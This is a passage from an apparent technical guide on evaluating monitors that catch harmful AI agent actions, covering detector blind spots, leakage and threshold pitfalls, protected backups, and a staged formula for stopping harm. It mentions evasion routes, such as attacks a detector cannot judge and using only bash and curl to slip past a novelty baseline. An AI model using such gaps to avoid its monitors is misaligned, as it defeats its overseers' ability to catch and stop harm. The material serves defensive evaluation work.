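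The last five detectors could judge only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the rest did not involve a write with usable size data. Chen and colleagues report the other 32 as not covered, which is fair when comparing methods. But an organisation that relies on one detector will miss every attack it cannot judge. Counting those attacks as missed lowers the decision tree's recall from 65% to 27%.

The 60 harmless runs came from only 20 tasks, with three runs each, so they are not 60 independent tests. The researchers therefore resampled whole tasks. For AIDE, this gives a 95% interval of 33% to 73% for the false-positive rate, whereas treating the runs as independent would give roughly 41% to 65%.

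In all 21 attack runs whose provenance records the researchers examined, the records showed which file had changed and that the agent had written it. They showed the same in all 21 matching harmless runs, so although such records are very useful to an investigator, they did not distinguish attacks from ordinary updates.

The study also tested backups, and those the agent could not reach survived an attack meant to destroy them and allowed recovery from all eight kinds of corruption tested. Protected backups give reviewers more time because harmful changes can be reversed. However, restoring a backup may discard legitimate work, and it does not undo anything the agent did elsewhere while following the corrupted instructions.

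The exact rates may not apply to other agents, because the study tested one agent on four kinds of work. But the tradeoff between catching every change and ignoring legitimate ones should occur wherever an agent updates its own files.

### Errors that inflate results

**Shared training and test data.** Many detectors examine overlapping windows of events. If each window contains 20 events and starts one event after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 19. Splitting the windows at random then puts nearly identical ones in both the training and test data, so the detector can score well by recognising events from its training data. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, avoids this by starting each window after the previous one ends.

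For agents, it is safer not to split a session, or repeated runs of the same task, between the training and test data, and to test on later sessions than those used for training. Google trained its detector on data that ended 90 days before the volunteers began.

Developers can also leak test data into a detector by hand, by correcting it in response to the test cases it fails. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, the developers corrected their detector after tests revealed some failures, and they stopped treating those cases as unseen tests. They could still use the cases to check that the corrections worked, but not to measure how the detector would handle new cases.

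A monitor can look better than it is if the harmless test data is too easy. AIDE flagged all 32 harmless runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the 28 in which it did not. If Chen and colleagues had used only the second group as harmless data, AIDE would have had 95% recall and no false alarms. A test for coding agents likewise needs harmless sessions in which agents install packages, read credentials and contact outside servers.

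A simple baseline can reveal that a test is too easy. Guerra and colleagues compared several learned detectors with a baseline that flagged any program name or path not in the training data. At the chosen thresholds, the baseline balanced precision and recall better than every learned detector on all four datasets, although no method worked well on three of them. An attack that uses only `bash` and `curl` would evade such a baseline on most developers' machines. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the lack of a suitable baseline as a common mistake in the field.

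Choosing a monitor's threshold on the test set can inflate its measured performance. An evaluator who sets the threshold just below the score of the least suspicious test attack will always get 100% recall. Choosing among saved versions of a model by their test results has a similar effect. Moon and colleagues found that four of the nine published detectors they inspected used test labels to make such choices. When they chose the versions of two detectors without those labels, a summary score that ranges from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33. The detectors' ranking did not change, so the original results could still support a comparison between detectors, but not a claim about how well they perform.

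One sound way to set the threshold is to use the highest score among *N* harmless sessions set aside for this purpose. If future harmless sessions resemble these, each has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. With 1,000 such sessions, the example organisation would get about ten false alerts a day, and with 10,000 it would get about one. When Moon and colleagues reduced the amount of data for one detector, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

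Most evaluations stop when the alert fires, which is too early to show whether the monitor works. Exclusion rules may still hide the alert, a reviewer may dismiss it, or the response may come too late.

### The chance of stopping the harm

Adding suppression and response time to the earlier formula for staged review gives the share of harmful sessions that somebody stops:

**P(stopped) = P(alert fires) × P(survives suppression) × P(read correctly) × P(acted on in time)**

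As before, each stage counts only the sessions that reach it. Suppose a team plants 50 tests and follows each one to the end.

| Stage | Tests remaining | Share passing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 50 | |
| Alert fired | 45 | 90% |
| Alert survived suppression | 41 | 91% |
| Reviewer read it correctly | 33 | 80% |
| Someone acted in time | 20 | 61% |

The monitor's recall is 90%, but the organisation stops only 40% of the tests. A perfect detection rule would raise this to about 44% if the shares of alerts read correctly and then acted on in time stayed the same. Acting in time on 90% of the alerts that reviewers read correctly would raise it to about 59%.

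Following the same tests through every stage is better than measuring each stage separately and multiplying the results, because separate measurements can hide connections between stages. For example, a fast theft may be easy to detect but hard to stop. Twenty successes in 50 tests are still consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

People who protect buildings have long used similar calculations. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a Sandia Laboratories method for calculating the probability of interrupting an intruder from detection, assessment, communication, delay and response time. In a Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), cutting the guards' response time from 146 to 90 seconds raises that probability from 54% to 88% with the same sensors. These figures come from an exercise, not from measurements of real intrusions, but they illustrate how much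 a faster response alone can help.

### A minimal evaluation

The example organisation could run a useful evaluation in four weeks. Before the evaluation starts, the team writes down what counts as harm and when each kind becomes irreversible. It also freezes the rules, thresholds, exclusions and model prompts, and records their versions with every verdict.

| Question | Method | Extra review time |
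|---|---|---|
| How many false alerts reach reviewers? | Count dismissed alerts each day and recheck a few | Little |
| How many harmful actions does someone stop? | Plant 50 varied tests, including some at night and on weekends | About 8 hours |
| What do the exclusions hide? | Review 60 suppressed alerts chosen at random | 10 hours |
| What does the monitor miss? | Review 100 unflagged sessions at random and 200 from groups where misses are likely | 50 hours |
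| How long does each step take? | Record the times of the action, alert, first review and intervention | None |

The review times assume ten minutes per item and total about 68 hours. The organisation's three reviewers have only about an hour to spare between them each day, so they would need extra help during the month. If the 60 suppressed alerts are all harmless, the upper bound on the harmful share is 5%. For the 100 random sessions, the same result would give a bound no lower than 3%, but these sessions may reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

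The team should publish the counts as well as the percentages, and list the kinds of harm it did not test for. If it changes a rule because of a failed test, it needs new tests to measure the revised rule.

Repeating 20 varied tests whenever the agent's or the monitor's model changes is a safeguard that takes little effort. If the monitor's miss rate has risen to 20%, it has about a 99% chance of missing at least one of the tests.
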